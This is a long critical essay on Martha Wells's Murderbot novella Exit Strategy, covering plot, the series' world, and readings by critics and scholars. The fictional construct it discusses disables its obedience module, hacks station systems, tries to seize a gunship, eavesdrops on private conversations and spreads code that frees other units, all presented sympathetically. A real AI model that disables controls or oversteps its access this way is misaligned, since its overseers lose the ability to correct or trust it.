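# Martha Wells's Exit Strategy (2018): the fourth Murderbot novella

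## The story before the fourth book, 2017 to August 2018

*Exit Strategy* is a science fiction novella by the American writer Martha Wells, and the fourth book in her series The Murderbot Diaries. Tor.com published it on 2 October 2018. The narrator is a SecUnit (security unit), a manufactured guard made of machine parts and human tissue, which its owners used to rent out to clients. It privately calls itself Murderbot. About four years before the series begins, it disabled the device that made it obey. In *Exit Strategy* it decides on its own to go to the space station where its enemies have their headquarters and rescue Dr. Mensah, who bought its freedom.

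That decision is why people interested in AI read the book. Once free of its controls, Murderbot watches television and then protects someone, whereas the machine in the usual story starts killing people. Wells said in Breaking the Glass Slipper's *Five Questions with Martha Wells* (2018) that Murderbot wants neither to kill humans nor to become one, and would mostly like to work out in peace what it does want. The danger in the books comes from owners, and Scientific American's *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells* presents the series as a warning about technology companies that would enslave robots for profit. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (2021), by the literary scholar Slocombe and the computer scientist Dennis, uses the novellas as scenarios for a problem in real AI design.

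Wells, who has a degree in anthropology from Texas A&M University, wrote fantasy long before she wrote about robots. Her fantasy novels go back to 1993, according to Locus' *Martha Wells* (2018). She had the idea for Murderbot while finishing another of them. She told the host of a book-club podcast, Life's Library's *All Systems Red* (2020), that she first planned a short story in which Murderbot died at the end, but found that too depressing and let the story grow into a novella. Tor.com bought it and asked for a second. By the time she had written the second, she could see where the story was heading and wanted to write two more.

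*All Systems Red* came out in May 2017 and won both the Hugo and the Nebula award for best novella. *Artificial Condition* followed in May 2018, *Rogue Protocol* in August and *Exit Strategy* in October. Wells had finished the fourth book before the second was published. In a September 2017 interview with The Verge, *Sci-fi author Martha Wells on writing a series about a robot*, she said the four had "an overarching story, with the fourth one bringing the arc to a conclusion". *Exit Strategy* is therefore an ending, and much of its force depends on earlier events, although Wells later continued the series, adding four more books by May 2026.

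### The Corporation Rim and its machines

The books take place far in the future, when people travel between star systems through wormholes. Corporations rule a region called the Corporation Rim, where a company can own a thinking machine and hold a person to decades of indentured labour. Preservation, the society that Dr. Mensah leads, is outside the Rim and independent of corporations. Some machines are bots, which are wholly inorganic and range from cargo lifters to starship pilots. Others, such as SecUnits, are constructs, which combine machine parts with cloned human tissue, including nerve tissue. People, bots, constructs and security systems exchange data over a wireless network called the feed. Murderbot spends much of its time on it, looking through other people's cameras, bargaining with ships and downloading serials. Each construct contains a governor module, a device that punishes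 or blocks any action the owner has not allowed. A construct that no governor module controls is called "rogue".

Murderbot's former owner is a bond company, which the narrator always calls "the company". In an *Exclusive Interview* about the first book, Wells described it as basically an insurance company that rents SecUnits to its clients. In *Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018), the narrator explains that constructs such as SecUnits were originally meant to be only about as smart as the dimmer bots. But guards like that need human supervisors, who cost money, so the makers built smarter constructs, which had anxiety and depression as side effects. Dr. Mensah calls this a "hellish compromise".

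Wells said on Life's Library that all SecUnits are conscious, so Murderbot did not wake up when it hacked its module. The other SecUnits are conscious but under complete control. She told The Verge that she wanted the line between robot and human to look arbitrary, drawn for the convenience of people who profit from it. Some humans in the Rim live in conditions not far from a SecUnit's. In the opening chapter of Wells's *Rogue Protocol* (2018), Murderbot shares a ship with labourers who have sold themselves for twenty years. Their contract covers shelter but charges them for food, energy and medical care. Murderbot observes that it at least never had to pay the company for its own repairs and ammunition.

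### The first three books

Murderbot hacked its governor module long before *All Systems Red* opens. In the first lines, which BingeBooks' *All Systems Red* reprints, it remarks that it could have become a mass murderer, but it discovered the entertainment channels and has since got through nearly 35,000 hours of serials, films, books and music. It keeps working because, if it were discovered, its organic parts would be destroyed and the rest scrapped. Its clients are a small survey team from Preservation, led by Mensah. Three of the others, Ratthi, Pin-Lee and Gurathin, matter again in the fourth book. When a creature bursts out of a crater and seizes one of the scientists, Murderbot ignores the commands from its governor module and drags her out of the creature's mouth. Then, with a gentleness the job hardly required, it opens its helmet so that her panicking colleague can see a human face,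 and talks him up the slope.

The team soon finds that somebody has deleted hazards from its survey data. It then finds that everyone in DeltFall, another survey group on the planet, is dead. At the DeltFall base, hostile SecUnits force a combat override module into Murderbot's neck. The module would give control of Murderbot to whoever sent the SecUnits, so Murderbot tries to kill itself before the module takes effect. Alex Brown, in Reactor's *The Martha Wells Book Club* (2025), reads the fight as Murderbot's rage at losing control of its own body. The humans' response matters more for the later books. They repair Murderbot and remove the module, and in doing so learn that their guard has no working governor and has 57 deaths on its record. After some argument, most of them agree to trust it.

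The killers work for GrayCris, a corporation that wants sole access to alien remnants on the planet. A vanished civilisation left these remnants in the soil, and many agreements forbid almost anyone to touch them. Murderbot pretends to betray its clients in return for its freedom. While it bargains, the team launches an emergency beacon, and the blast nearly destroys Murderbot as it shields Mensah.

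Murderbot wakes up repaired, with its memory intact and its governor module still disabled, and learns that Mensah has bought its contract. On Preservation it could live without armour and study whatever it liked, under a human guardian. That night it steals a surveyor's uniform and boards a cargo ship by posing as a happy servant bot returning to a beloved guardian. SuperSummary's *All Systems Red* explains the departure as a wish to make its own decisions, despite its affection for Mensah. Wells gave a similar explanation on Life's Library, saying that Murderbot "didn't want to have decisions made for it anymore", though she doubted that it had put this into words for itself. It had no quarrel with Mensah or her team when it left, and in *Exit Strategy* it has to face them again.

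Leaving did not make Murderbot legally free. It notes at the start of the second book that it is "still property" anywhere in the Rim. It trades its media collection to automated ships for passage, and one of them, a research vessel, is far more intelligent than a cargo run requires. Murderbot names it ART, where the A stands for Asshole, and the two become friends. ART takes up to a centimetre off Murderbot's arms and legs, gives it some body hair, and disables the data port in its neck where the override module had been inserted. With these changes and some code to make its walk less regular, Murderbot can pass among strangers as an augmented human (a person with implants), and it starts to take work as a security consultant.

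Murderbot makes the journey to find out about the 57 deaths. The company had purged its memory of them, but a purge affects only its data storage, and images survived in the organic parts of its head. The name Murderbot comes from what it thought it had done. At Ganaka Pit, the abandoned mine where the killings happened, it finds old security recordings of two technicians discussing strange code in their system. According to SuperSummary, a rival mining operation had sent the code, hoping to shut the mine down temporarily, and the malware drove Murderbot and the other SecUnits to kill their clients.

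Wells told The Verge that the massacre caused Murderbot to hack its governor module, the company's control device. The module was therefore in place during the killings and evidently did not prevent them. After disabling it, Murderbot went back to guarding people. The discovery clears Murderbot of intent and removes the best reason anyone in the story had for thinking that a rogue SecUnit must be murderous.

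*Rogue Protocol* supplies the evidence against GrayCris. Murderbot sees a news interview in which Mensah looks tired. It has also been reading about an abandoned GrayCris terraforming project at Milu, and concludes that the project was probably a cover for digging up alien remnants. Proof would strengthen the case against GrayCris and might make journalists forget about a missing SecUnit. It would also let Mensah go home, "and I could stop worrying about her".

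At Milu, Murderbot meets a team that has come to assess the derelict facility. The team includes Miki, a human-form bot whose guardian, Don Abene, is one of the researchers. The team's two hired security guards, Wilken and Gerth, turn out to be working for GrayCris. Murderbot disarms both and gets the humans away, but a combat bot forces its way onto their shuttle and destroys Miki before Murderbot can stop it. When the fourth book begins, Murderbot still wishes it could delete the attack from its memory.

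Murderbot leaves with two kinds of evidence, which Wells lists in the first chapter of *Exit Strategy*. One is data from the digging machines about what GrayCris took out of the ground. The other is a memory clip on which Wilken and Gerth had kept an orderly record of their past jobs for the corporation. Murderbot guesses that they meant to use the record for blackmail, or as protection against an employer who might want them dead. Murderbot could send the evidence to Mensah but decides to take it to her in person.

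### The narrator

Murderbot narrates the whole story. Wells usually writes in the third person, but she said on Life's Library that this was somebody trapped in a situation and she wanted to get into its feelings about it. In Locus' *Martha Wells* (2024) she called its inner voice very similar to her own, and said that she had used it to talk about her anxiety and depression. The narration is sarcastic and full of brackets and notes to self. It is also biased in small ways that are easy to miss. For example, Murderbot always distinguishes humans from augmented humans, though the humans themselves barely do. It does this because someone with implants would have had a better chance of noticing the hack.

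The last lines of *All Systems Red* reveal that Murderbot is addressing Mensah, whom it calls its favourite human. DeNiro (2023), in *Life Lessons From a Murderbot*, reads the entire novella as a letter to her, an attempt at connection that neither justifies nor apologises. By the time Murderbot talks about Mensah in the later books, it has already written her a book to explain why it left.

Bourke and Wells differ somewhat on how far to believe Murderbot about its own feelings. Bourke (2018), in *Murderbot's Inconvenient Emotions*, calls it an unreliable narrator of its "emotional landscape", except on anxiety and frustration, where she finds it very reliable. Wells puts it more mildly, telling Life's Library that Murderbot has trouble talking about its feelings to humans but is "pretty clear about them in some ways to itself". The text gives some support to both. Murderbot seldom hides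 a feeling altogether. It names the feeling and then plays it down, and readers can usually discount the last qualifiers, as when it sees Mensah's tired face in the news and reports that it "felt a little guilty, sort of, almost".

The habit developed because showing feelings was dangerous for most of Murderbot's existence. When ART tells it not to sulk, Murderbot answers that sulking would have brought punishment from the governor module, and attaches recordings of what the punishment felt like. After it hacked the module, showing temper or fondness could have given it away. It used to wear a helmet with an opaque faceplate, and without one it has poor control of its expression. Its system readings show its feelings more openly than its narration does. It tracks its own performance as a percentage, and in *Exit Strategy* the figure rises half a point when a shop lets it shut a privacy door.

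Murderbot deflects most plainly on its way to deliver the evidence. It says it is not sure it wants to see Mensah again, then corrects itself and says it is not sure it wants her to see it. It would rather not deal with the feelings involved now, "Or ever, actually". It could break into wherever she is staying and leave the memory clips among her belongings, with a note it has thought a lot about.

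## The rescue of Dr. Mensah, decision by decision

Murderbot's plan to leave Mensah the evidence and a note fails at HaveRatton Station, where it has to change ships. Gizmodo Australia published this part of the story before the book came out. Murderbot is travelling alone on a cargo transport it calls Ship, whose bot pilot has very little intelligence. As they approach, the Port Authority orders Ship away from its usual dock to one next to the station's armed response team. Murderbot can't tell whether this is about itself or about Wilken and Gerth, the GrayCris agents Ship once carried. It decides the reason doesn't matter, because it can't be aboard if anyone is waiting.

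Murderbot could send Ship to a different dock, but Ship is recorded as travelling empty. If an empty ship chose its own dock, the station might think raiders had taken it and open fire. Murderbot puts the chance of Ship accidentally betraying it at 84 per cent, but still doesn't want Ship hurt. So it puts on an evacuation suit, leaves by the airlock on the far side and pulls itself along the hull, deleting the last traces of itself from Ship's memory. It finds a cargo bot working on another transport and asks to go inside. The bot agrees, because humans tell their bots to report thieves but don't think to tell them to refuse a polite request from another bot.

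From a walkway over the docks, Murderbot glances down with the rest of the crowd and sees 23 heavily armed people in powered suits preparing to board Ship, with 47 security drones circling above them. The station's own guards are standing back, so somebody has paid to bring in a private force, from a security company called Palisade. Nobody needs that many soldiers to search for documents, so Murderbot checks whether they have come for it by taking nearly an hour of intercepted radio traffic from a station drone and searching it for the word "SecUnit". One guard wonders whether the thing has its controller with it. Another answers that it has no controller, which is why they call them rogues.

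Murderbot changed its appearance again on the voyage by growing its hair two centimetres. Compared with an old picture, its face looked more human, which it disliked. Now it needs clothes without bullet holes and has to go into a shop for the first time. It is tempted to wear long skirts and caftans, preferably all at once, as a buffer against the world. But it has only recently learned what to do with its arms, and extra cloth would make mistakes more likely. Hats and scarves would attract more scans, because a SecUnit in hiding would want them. It settles for boots, trousers with sealable pockets, a collared shirt that hides the port in its neck and a hooded jacket. The outfit is almost the same as the old one, and Murderbot likes these clothes, "Maybe because I'd picked them myself."

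### Working out where Mensah is

Murderbot is still in the shopping mall, downloading serials and transport schedules, when a news search finds a report that GrayCris has accused Mensah of corporate espionage. Journalists cannot find her. Murderbot works backwards through the reports and finds records from Port FreeCommerce, the station where the company has its main base, showing that four of her team left for Preservation about thirty cycles (roughly days) ago. Mensah was supposed to follow with the others but didn't. A GrayCris press release, buried in another story, says that she has gone to TranRollinHyfa, a station where close to two hundred corporations, including GrayCris, have their headquarters. Some journalists guess that she went to testify against GrayCris, others that she went to answer its charges. Preservation and the company, the only parties likely to know, confirm that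 she is there but say nothing else.

Murderbot infers from this that Mensah was kidnapped, by reasoning about insurance. GrayCris has already tried to kill her once. A bond to cover her on a visit to its home station would be expensive to buy, and even more expensive for the company to honour, since it might have to send gunships to get her out. The company would have insisted on the safer, cheaper option of keeping her on Port FreeCommerce and making the witnesses come to her. Mensah isn't stupid either, so Murderbot concludes that she did not go voluntarily. The argument relies on the company's love of money, which Murderbot knows well, and it turns out to be correct.

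The timing still makes no sense. If GrayCris wanted to silence anyone, it should have acted before the witnesses testified and talked to journalists. Something must have panicked it since then. At the end of the first chapter, Murderbot swears as it realises that the cause was its own trip to Milu, which was meant to help Mensah but has put her in danger. *Murderbot's Inconvenient Emotions* explains the motive. Murderbot reasons that GrayCris thinks Mensah has been giving it instructions. That is a natural mistake in a society where every SecUnit has an owner, although the guards at the dock had been clear that Murderbot had no controller.

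Nobody asks Murderbot to rescue Mensah. Bourke's review attributes the decision to responsibility, since GrayCris took Mensah in reaction to what Murderbot did. But Murderbot could have taken responsibility without attempting a rescue. According to SuperSummary's *Exit Strategy*, it mails the clips to Mensah's family on Preservation during a stopover. The evidence then no longer depends on Murderbot's survival, and Murderbot has finished the job it set itself at Milu. It could disappear, but it continues to TranRollinHyfa even though it suspects that GrayCris may be using Mensah to lure it there.

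The decision means that Murderbot has to leave HaveRatton on a fast passenger ship with a crew, something it has always avoided, before Palisade starts checking automated transports. It had doubted that it could fool the weapons scanners and the identity and payment systems at once. Part of the problem is solved by Wilken and Gerth's emergency bag, which Murderbot ended up with and which is full of currency cards and identity markers. The markers go under the skin and are meant for visitors from outside the Rim, whom corporations track less closely than their own people. Murderbot peels back the skin at its shoulder, inserts one and takes the identity of Jian, from Parthalos Absalo.

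Murderbot has pretended to be human on and off since it left Mensah, but it has never carried official identification as one. It chose its clothes for itself, but it wears the marker, which identifies it as a person called Jian, only because the rescue requires it. "It was weird", Murderbot reports, and it doesn't like it. A human could at least cut the marker out, it thinks, whereas the corporate logos that label some of its own parts as company property are permanent.

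Murderbot stops enjoying even its serials. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Exit Strategy Quotes*, it distinguishes watching them because it is safe on a transport from watching them to avoid thinking about "all the ways I'd screwed up".

### The false ransom

Near TranRollinHyfa, Murderbot detects one of the company's gunships and hacks into it. The company sent it to fetch Mensah, but the station refuses to let it dock and the mission is on hold. Pin-Lee, Ratthi and Gurathin have gone ahead to the station by shuttle. The Frumious Consortium's *Exit Strategy by Martha Wells* (2022) observes that the team had, in theory, the resources of a bond company and the diplomatic influence of Preservation. But they are a lawyer, a biologist and a technical expert on a hostile station, watched by GrayCris agents.

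The agents are watching for Murderbot too, but its choice of clothes helps it avoid notice. According to TV Tropes' *The Murderbot Diaries*, they are searching for people who obscure their faces with hats, scarves, hoods or tattoos, and Murderbot walks past them with its hood down.

Murderbot could look for Mensah alone and avoid a reunion it has been dreading, but the humans are negotiating with GrayCris and know things the news hasn't reported. It intercepts the agents' communications so the team can slip away to meet it, and they talk in a slow sightseeing vehicle where nobody can listen. Pin-Lee confirms what Murderbot had worked out at HaveRatton, that GrayCris has abducted Mensah, and adds that the ransom is more than they can afford.

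An attack on the GrayCris headquarters would be hopeless because Mensah is behind a security barrier, so the team decides to make GrayCris bring her out. They will offer a payment that doesn't exist and arrange an exchange outside the barrier, where Murderbot can track her emergency implant and take her back. The plan puts Pin-Lee and the others in a room with the people who abducted their friend, holding a financial document that a careful check would expose. If GrayCris discovers the deception too early, the team loses its only way to get her outside the barrier.

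GrayCris's representative, Serrat, sees through the forgery and draws a hidden weapon. Murderbot chokes Serrat unconscious. At that moment the implant activates and shows Mensah in a transit pipe on her way to the hotel, so the forgery has lasted just long enough.

GrayCris still wrongly believes that Mensah sent Murderbot to Milu, and Murderbot tells one of the company's operatives the truth. According to TV Tropes, which doesn't name the man, Murderbot says it is a rogue unit and was not following Mensah's orders. He scoffs that a rogue SecUnit would have left a trail of bodies, and Murderbot, annoyed, threatens to start the trail right there. The operative can't believe the truth because Murderbot has behaved too well, but the threat fits his idea of a rogue. The bluff works only because people assume that rogue SecUnits kill, a prejudice Murderbot has spent four books disproving. Each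 time Murderbot uses that prejudice to threaten someone, it gives people another reason to hold it.

### The fight on the station

Mensah reaches the hotel's platform under guard. Murderbot creates a diversion that makes it hard to see, deals with the human guards, disables a Palisade SecUnit and gets her away. According to SuperSummary, the two board a transit pipe, make a dangerous jump onto the platform of an empty office and head for the port, where the team's shuttle is waiting.

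Then the station announces an emergency lockdown. GrayCris has bought off station security, and heavy barriers drop between Mensah and the dock. Murderbot pleads with the security staff to let her through, and they raise a barrier just long enough for her to slide underneath. Murderbot stays on the other side with three enemy units chasing it.

Murderbot has persuaded Mensah to go, and it expects to be destroyed. TV Tropes quotes its account of the moment, in which Murderbot concedes that it "sounds all self-sacrificing and dramatic, telling it this way". It says it was mostly thinking that there would be four dead SecUnits on the floor instead of one. It could accept GrayCris sending SecUnits after itself, but GrayCris had sent them after its client, and "No one gets to walk away from that". Some of this is anger, as Murderbot admits. But its readiness to die doesn't depend on hating the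 SecUnits it fights, which are under orders, as it once was.

Murderbot disables two of the SecUnits. It has an advantage over ordinary SecUnits because it is free. Slocombe and Dennis quote the novella's explanation that a governor module punishes a SecUnit for hacking systems, or even for searching for another unit's hacks, unless a human directs it to. Murderbot can therefore turn a station's machines against opposing SecUnits while those units wait for instructions. It takes control of the nearby drones and cargo bots and uses them to create chaos.

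The third opponent is a Combat SecUnit, a more dangerous type built for killing rather than guarding, and it hacks back. Murderbot recognises it in a list of four reactions, quoted on Goodreads. Murderbot is flattered that somebody thought it dangerous enough to pay for one, and bets that the port's security service did not approve the contract; the fourth reaction is "oh shit I'm going to die".

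With its usual methods failing, Murderbot tries an offer. According to TV Tropes, Murderbot says it can show the Combat SecUnit how to hack its own governor module so that it can do whatever it wants. The Combat SecUnit replies that it wants to kill Murderbot. They have never met before, and Murderbot is confused and has no answer.

The reply seems to refute the idea that machines would be kind if people stopped controlling them. Murderbot happened to want to watch serials and keep its clients alive, but another construct might want something else. In *Network Effect*, the 2020 novel that follows, somebody asks a newly freed SecUnit a similar question, and it says that it wants to help. Both answers fit what the machines were made for, since the first was built to kill people and the second to protect them, but those purposes don't determine what either would still want after years of freedom.

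One line in the middle of a fight may not show what the Combat SecUnit really wants. It is still under control when it speaks, and its owners have sent it to do what it says it wants. In *Artificial Condition*, a captive ComfortUnit (a construct made for sex) suggests killing all the humans, and Murderbot suspects that the words came from the unit's owner. Slocombe and Dennis point out that Murderbot also sensed the unit's real hatred of its owner. A governed machine's statement can express its orders, its own wishes or some of each, and the Combat SecUnit can't prove which. It also has good reason to distrust an enemy who offers it freedom only after running out of other ideas.

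Murderbot is being reckless in offering to free the Combat SecUnit. If the Combat SecUnit had accepted, it could have killed Murderbot and then anyone else on the dock. Murderbot had taken a similar chance with the ComfortUnit, which it released after telling it only not to hurt anyone on that station, an instruction it couldn't enforce. Murderbot offers other units freedom without any guarantee that they will behave well, just as nobody had that guarantee about Murderbot.

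The Combat SecUnit corners Murderbot, but then a nearby gate starts to open. Two of the humans have left the shuttle and come back to open it by hand, and Murderbot dives through just in time. It had planned for everyone else to leave without it. The two humans were as safe as they were going to be, and they risked that safety to rescue a machine that had already assumed it would not survive.

### The company's gunship

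The shuttle escapes with a Palisade ship chasing it, and Murderbot, badly injured, calls the company's gunship for help despite the risk to itself. SuperSummary's *Exit Strategy* explains that the call may save the humans but lead to Murderbot's destruction, since the company could reclaim its former property and destroy it. The gunship takes the shuttle in, but the company demands an expensive new bond before it will carry Murderbot, which it classes as an "unsecured deadly weapon".

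Murderbot responds by trying to take over the ship. It is hurt and overwhelmed, but it is still an armed rogue unit about to use force on a crew that has just picked it up, which is what people in the Rim fear. It has no governor module to stop it, but Mensah stops it by talking to it, and Pin-Lee negotiates the payment. Giving way is hard for Murderbot, because it has to stand there while its former owner sets a price for having it aboard.

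Palisade's ship uses stolen company codes to send an attack through the gunship's defences. The attacker is sentient software without a body, and it begins to take the gunship's systems apart. If it succeeds, it will disable the crew members who have implants and open all the airlocks. A second Palisade craft is on its way to board.

The gunship's bot pilot is losing to the attacker. Rather than leave the defence to the pilot, Murderbot merges its mind with the pilot's, inside a ship owned by the company it hates. Together they look for something the attacker wants. Murderbot still has some dull recordings from Milu that, from the outside, resemble the data the attacker was sent to find, so they put them in the empty shuttle as bait. When the attacker transfers itself there, Murderbot and the pilot cut the shuttle loose, and the captain orders the crew to destroy it.

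The humans are safe, but Murderbot has overloaded itself by running its own mind and a warship's together. Its systems fail, its consciousness fragments, and it collapses.

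## Loyalty without an owner: the ending and its readers, 2018 to 2026

By the time Murderbot collapses on the gunship, it has repeatedly risked its life for Mensah, who never asked it to come and who owns it under the Corporation Rim's law. The joke in the publisher's blurb, which Fantasy Literature's *Exit Strategy by Martha Wells* reprints, is that Murderbot "wasn't programmed to care", so its decision to help her must be a glitch. But Murderbot's makers did build it to protect people, so its loyalty to Mensah could be a choice, or it could be a continuation of its old job without an employer.

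### "Programmed to help humans"

Murderbot itself argues that it is only doing its job. On the station, one of the women from Preservation tells Murderbot that it wanted to help some people it had met. Murderbot says it couldn't, because they had signed a labour contract, and adds that it is "programmed to help humans". She answers, "You're not programmed to watch media", and Murderbot concedes the point. SFBook's review of *Exit Strategy* (2018) quotes the exchange to show that Murderbot still denies wanting to help anyone.

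Her answer shows only that Murderbot has at least one desire that nobody designed. Its desire to protect people could still have been designed. Menendez (2022), a librarian who gave a symposium talk on the series, notes that SecUnits learn to throw themselves at danger regardless of the harm to themselves, which is roughly what Murderbot does at the port barrier. Its human nerve tissue may also make it grow attached to people, as humans do. It feels guilty about Mensah's abduction too, and guilt can compel someone almost as strongly as an order.

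None of this explains why Murderbot should be loyal to Mensah in particular. A SecUnit guards whoever has rented it, and the ones chasing Murderbot through the port were doing that job for GrayCris. The labourers weren't Murderbot's clients, but it wanted to help them. It had already left Mensah once, and after posting the evidence it could have stayed away. Guilt would have made staying away painful, but returning out of guilt would still have been a choice.

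Murderbot's fear is better evidence. When it and Mensah are reunited, she understands enough of what it is feeling to make it "melt", which it hates. It realises that it had never worried that she wasn't its friend: "I had been afraid that she was, and what it did to me". A guard only carrying out its function would have no reason to fear this, but the fear makes sense if Murderbot is free to leave and has noticed that it doesn't want to.

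Murderbot's makers probably gave it the habit of protecting people, and it probably decided for itself who was worth protecting. Most people get their tendency to care about others from biology and upbringing, and we still consider their friendships their own. Murderbot's upbringing was much worse, since the governor module enforced it with pain. But Murderbot has had years to drop those habits, and it did drop obedience.

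### Owners and guardians

Murderbot also has practical reasons to be wary of kind humans. Mensah freed it by buying it. That was probably the only protection she could give it in the Rim, but it made her the latest in a series of owners. Preservation doesn't treat constructs as property but requires each to have a human guardian. In the first book, Murderbot remarks that "guardian is a nicer word than owner", a line Menendez quotes. It also expected life on Preservation to mean acting like a human: "I'd have to change, make myself do things I didn't want to do."

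Eason (2023), in *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism*, an essay first published in 2020, argues that Preservation's guardianship law keeps it from treating machines fairly, even though it is a society without capitalism. Its citizens treat Murderbot as a person, while corporate citizens treat it as a machine. But the guardian, who is officially there for the construct's comfort, also makes humans more comfortable by supervising it. There may be no governor module on Preservation, Eason writes, "but there's not freedom, either". Eason finds a better example in ART, the research ship from the second book, which offered to alter Murderbot's body without conditions.

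The comparison is a little unfair to Preservation. ART made an offer to one passenger, whereas Preservation has to consider a whole population when its guest has energy weapons built into its arms. Some caution is reasonable. But the law applies to constructs because they are constructs, whatever they have done, and Murderbot had noticed this before it ran away.

### The recovery and the open choice

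As the ship reaches Preservation, Murderbot wakes up in a medical bay and begins a long repair of its own mind. Bourke, in *Murderbot's Inconvenient Emotions*, likes this part of the book best, when the shooting is over and Murderbot is holding conversations with the SecUnit equivalent of a concussion. Mensah and the others offer it shelter until it has fully recovered. After that it can decide what to do, even if all it wants is to watch media.

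Murderbot then receives several offers. The survey team would like it to provide security on their next expedition. The organisation behind the Milu assessment wants to hire "Security Consultant Rin", the human employer Murderbot had invented there. Mensah tells it about a small movement on Preservation to win full citizenship for constructs and advanced bots, and suggests that it could contribute an account of its life to a documentary. Murderbot finds the idea of the documentary attractive because, as Menendez explains, SecUnits in the serials it loves are always villains or villains' minions.

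The most important gift is from Pin-Lee, who gives Murderbot identity cards and money so that it will know it is "not some kind of prisoner or pet". The first time Murderbot left these people, it had to sneak away. Now they give it the means to leave, so if it stays, they can know it chose to. The cards are false because even Pin-Lee, a lawyer and its friend, can't give it a legal way to travel through the Rim and can only help it pass as somebody else. The book ends with Murderbot still undecided and content to have options.

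### "I don't want to be human"

During the recovery, Murderbot tells Mensah that it doesn't want to be human. She warns it that many humans won't understand, because they assume that anything that looks human must want to become one. Murderbot calls that assumption the dumbest thing it has ever heard.

Readers have written more warmly about this exchange than about any of the fights. Jana Nyman, one of three reviewers at Fantasy Literature, praises Wells for not writing another Pinocchio story. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Exit Strategy*, written by a trans woman, compares the assumption Mensah describes with the idea that trans women are men who want to be women. The reviewer says that she is a woman who wants to be a woman, and that she needs other people to treat her as one. Likewise, Murderbot wants people to treat it as the person it already is, and its artificial origins matter only now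 and then.

Many autistic readers recognise themselves in Murderbot, which dislikes touch and would rather watch a face through a security camera than look at it directly. For some of them, Murderbot's refusal to become human matters more than these shared traits. *Star Trek* often wins respect for the android Data by showing that he is just like everyone else, but that kind of story offers nothing to people who are quite different from those around them. Reid, a scholar who draws on her own experience as a queer autist, argues that Murderbot's lack of interest in becoming human overturns a convention of space opera.

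Anderson (2024), in *I Don't Want to Be Human*, compares the governor module to masking, the effort many autistic people make to hide their traits in order to get by. She also traces how Wells at first resisted readers' suggestions that Murderbot was autistic and more recently acknowledged being neurodivergent herself. The comparison is useful, though the module seems closer to the punishment that teaches people to mask. Murderbot does the masking itself, and has to do more of it once the module is disabled. It can stop only among people who know what it is. On TranRollinHyfa, it is relieved that it doesn't have to stare at Pin-Lee's face and worry whether its own expression looks normal.

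### The settlement in later stories

At the end of *Exit Strategy*, it is easy for the humans to make promises to Murderbot while it recovers. Wells's short story *Home* (2021), set soon afterwards, follows Mensah as she tries to keep them. Ephraim, her friend and fellow councillor, complains that she has brought a product of "surveillance capitalism and authoritarian enforcement" to the seat of their government. He doesn't dispute that Murderbot is a person, or that it qualifies as a refugee in a society founded by refugees, but he asks, "Can you separate that person from the purpose they were created for?" Mensah replies that she couldn't, and that "The person separated itself." Ephraim isn't convinced, and they agree only that the rest of the council will want the same conversation, probably several times.

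Mensah is in worse shape than she admits. The meeting room is exactly the size of the room where GrayCris held her, and she is in a cold sweat. A stream of messages from Murderbot keeps her in her chair. It is sending her official requisition forms, which it isn't supposed to have access to, for increasingly improbable weapons, ending with an enormous gunship. Mensah takes the joke as a refusal to pretend to be harmless, and the messages remind her of the moment on the station when Murderbot contacted her and she knew that rescue was possible.

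Later a journalist startles Mensah by a drinks cabinet, and Murderbot steps between them, counting down the seconds until security arrives. It tells her she can hug it if she needs to, an offer it also made in *Exit Strategy*, where it called this "the ultimate sacrifice". Mensah declines, because she knows it dislikes hugs and she won't lean on someone who doesn't want her to. "It's not terrible," it says. She asks whether it actually wants anything on the forms, and it asks for some small drones. Then it suggests she get help at the station's medical centre. That suggestion might be professional habit, since the company sells trauma support to rescued clients, but the company never required a SecUnit to offer hugs.

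*Home* also gives the council some reason to worry. Murderbot listens in on a private conversation between Mensah and her colleague Bharadwaj about the documentary, and reveals this by sending them a link to a weapons catalogue. Mensah forgives it, reasoning that it must be hard to respect other people's privacy when you have had to scheme for your own. The people responsible for the station's security could hardly be so forgiving. Bharadwaj thinks the documentary would look ridiculous if it glossed over how dangerous SecUnits can be, though she adds that they are only as dangerous as humans.

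In *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021), set between *Exit Strategy* and *Network Effect*, Murderbot lives on the station under an agreement not to hack its private systems, though it could do so at any time. When someone murders a traveller, Murderbot has to investigate without its usual access to the cameras, and it complains but complies. Indah, the senior security officer, distrusts it at first, but she gives it access to the security system after it has helped with the case, and at the end she pays it and offers it more work. The murderer turns out to be Balin, a port bot that conceals a combat machine. A distant mining operation secretly controls Balin, so the dangerous machine has a master, unlike Murderbot, which station security had been worrying about.

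Murderbot also has to choose a name that everyone on the station will see. It considers Rin, which would let people forget what it is, and settles on SecUnit. Menendez reads the choice as forcing the humans to deal with Murderbot as neither a bot nor a human.

*Platform Decay*, published in May 2026, extends the question to other SecUnits. Murderbot goes to a huge ring-shaped station to retrieve members of Mensah's family, with the help of Three, a SecUnit it freed in *Network Effect*. The Frumious Consortium's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* (2026) quotes a message in which Murderbot threatens to tear another SecUnit apart if it interferes with the rescue. Murderbot also attaches some of its own code for fooling weapons scanners and walking like a human, and tells the other unit to "find some different clothes". Three goes further and, according to SuperSummary's *Platform Decay*, chooses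 to stay behind and spread the code that disables governor modules.

This is a harder test than anything on Preservation. Murderbot had friends, money and time to recover, while the SecUnits on the ring get some code and advice about clothes. During the escape, Mensah's spouse Farai tells Murderbot that the searchers are looking for rogue SecUnits, and "Rogue SecUnits are always alone". She means that walking with a family is a good disguise, but most newly freed units do lack such company. The Frumious Consortium expects later books to deal with the consequences, which may be larger than Murderbot anticipated.

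### Arguments about its freedom

Menendez blames the corporations for Murderbot's difficulties. They build constructs with no freedom to refuse, then produce serials about murderous rogues so that customers think only a governor module can keep them safe. Denying that SecUnits are people is more profitable, and she concludes that constructs can become people only "outside of and against capitalism". Her account of the corporations fits the books very well, but her conclusion is too strong, because Preservation is already outside the corporate system and still hesitates. Ephraim makes no money from Murderbot, but he is afraid of it.

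Libertarians like the series too. The Libertarian Futurist Society made the first four novellas jointly a finalist for its Prometheus Award for best novel. Grossberg (2025), in *Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy*, credits Murderbot with something close to the libertarian principles of self-ownership and non-aggression, since it wants to be left alone and is mostly willing to leave others alone. He can also condemn the corporations for murder and for owning SecUnits, because libertarians object to anyone who starts using force. The contract labourers are more awkward for him, because they agreed to their terms and Wells plainly presents the result as a kind of slavery. The society she offers as an alternative is also awkward for him, because it gives away food and medical care.

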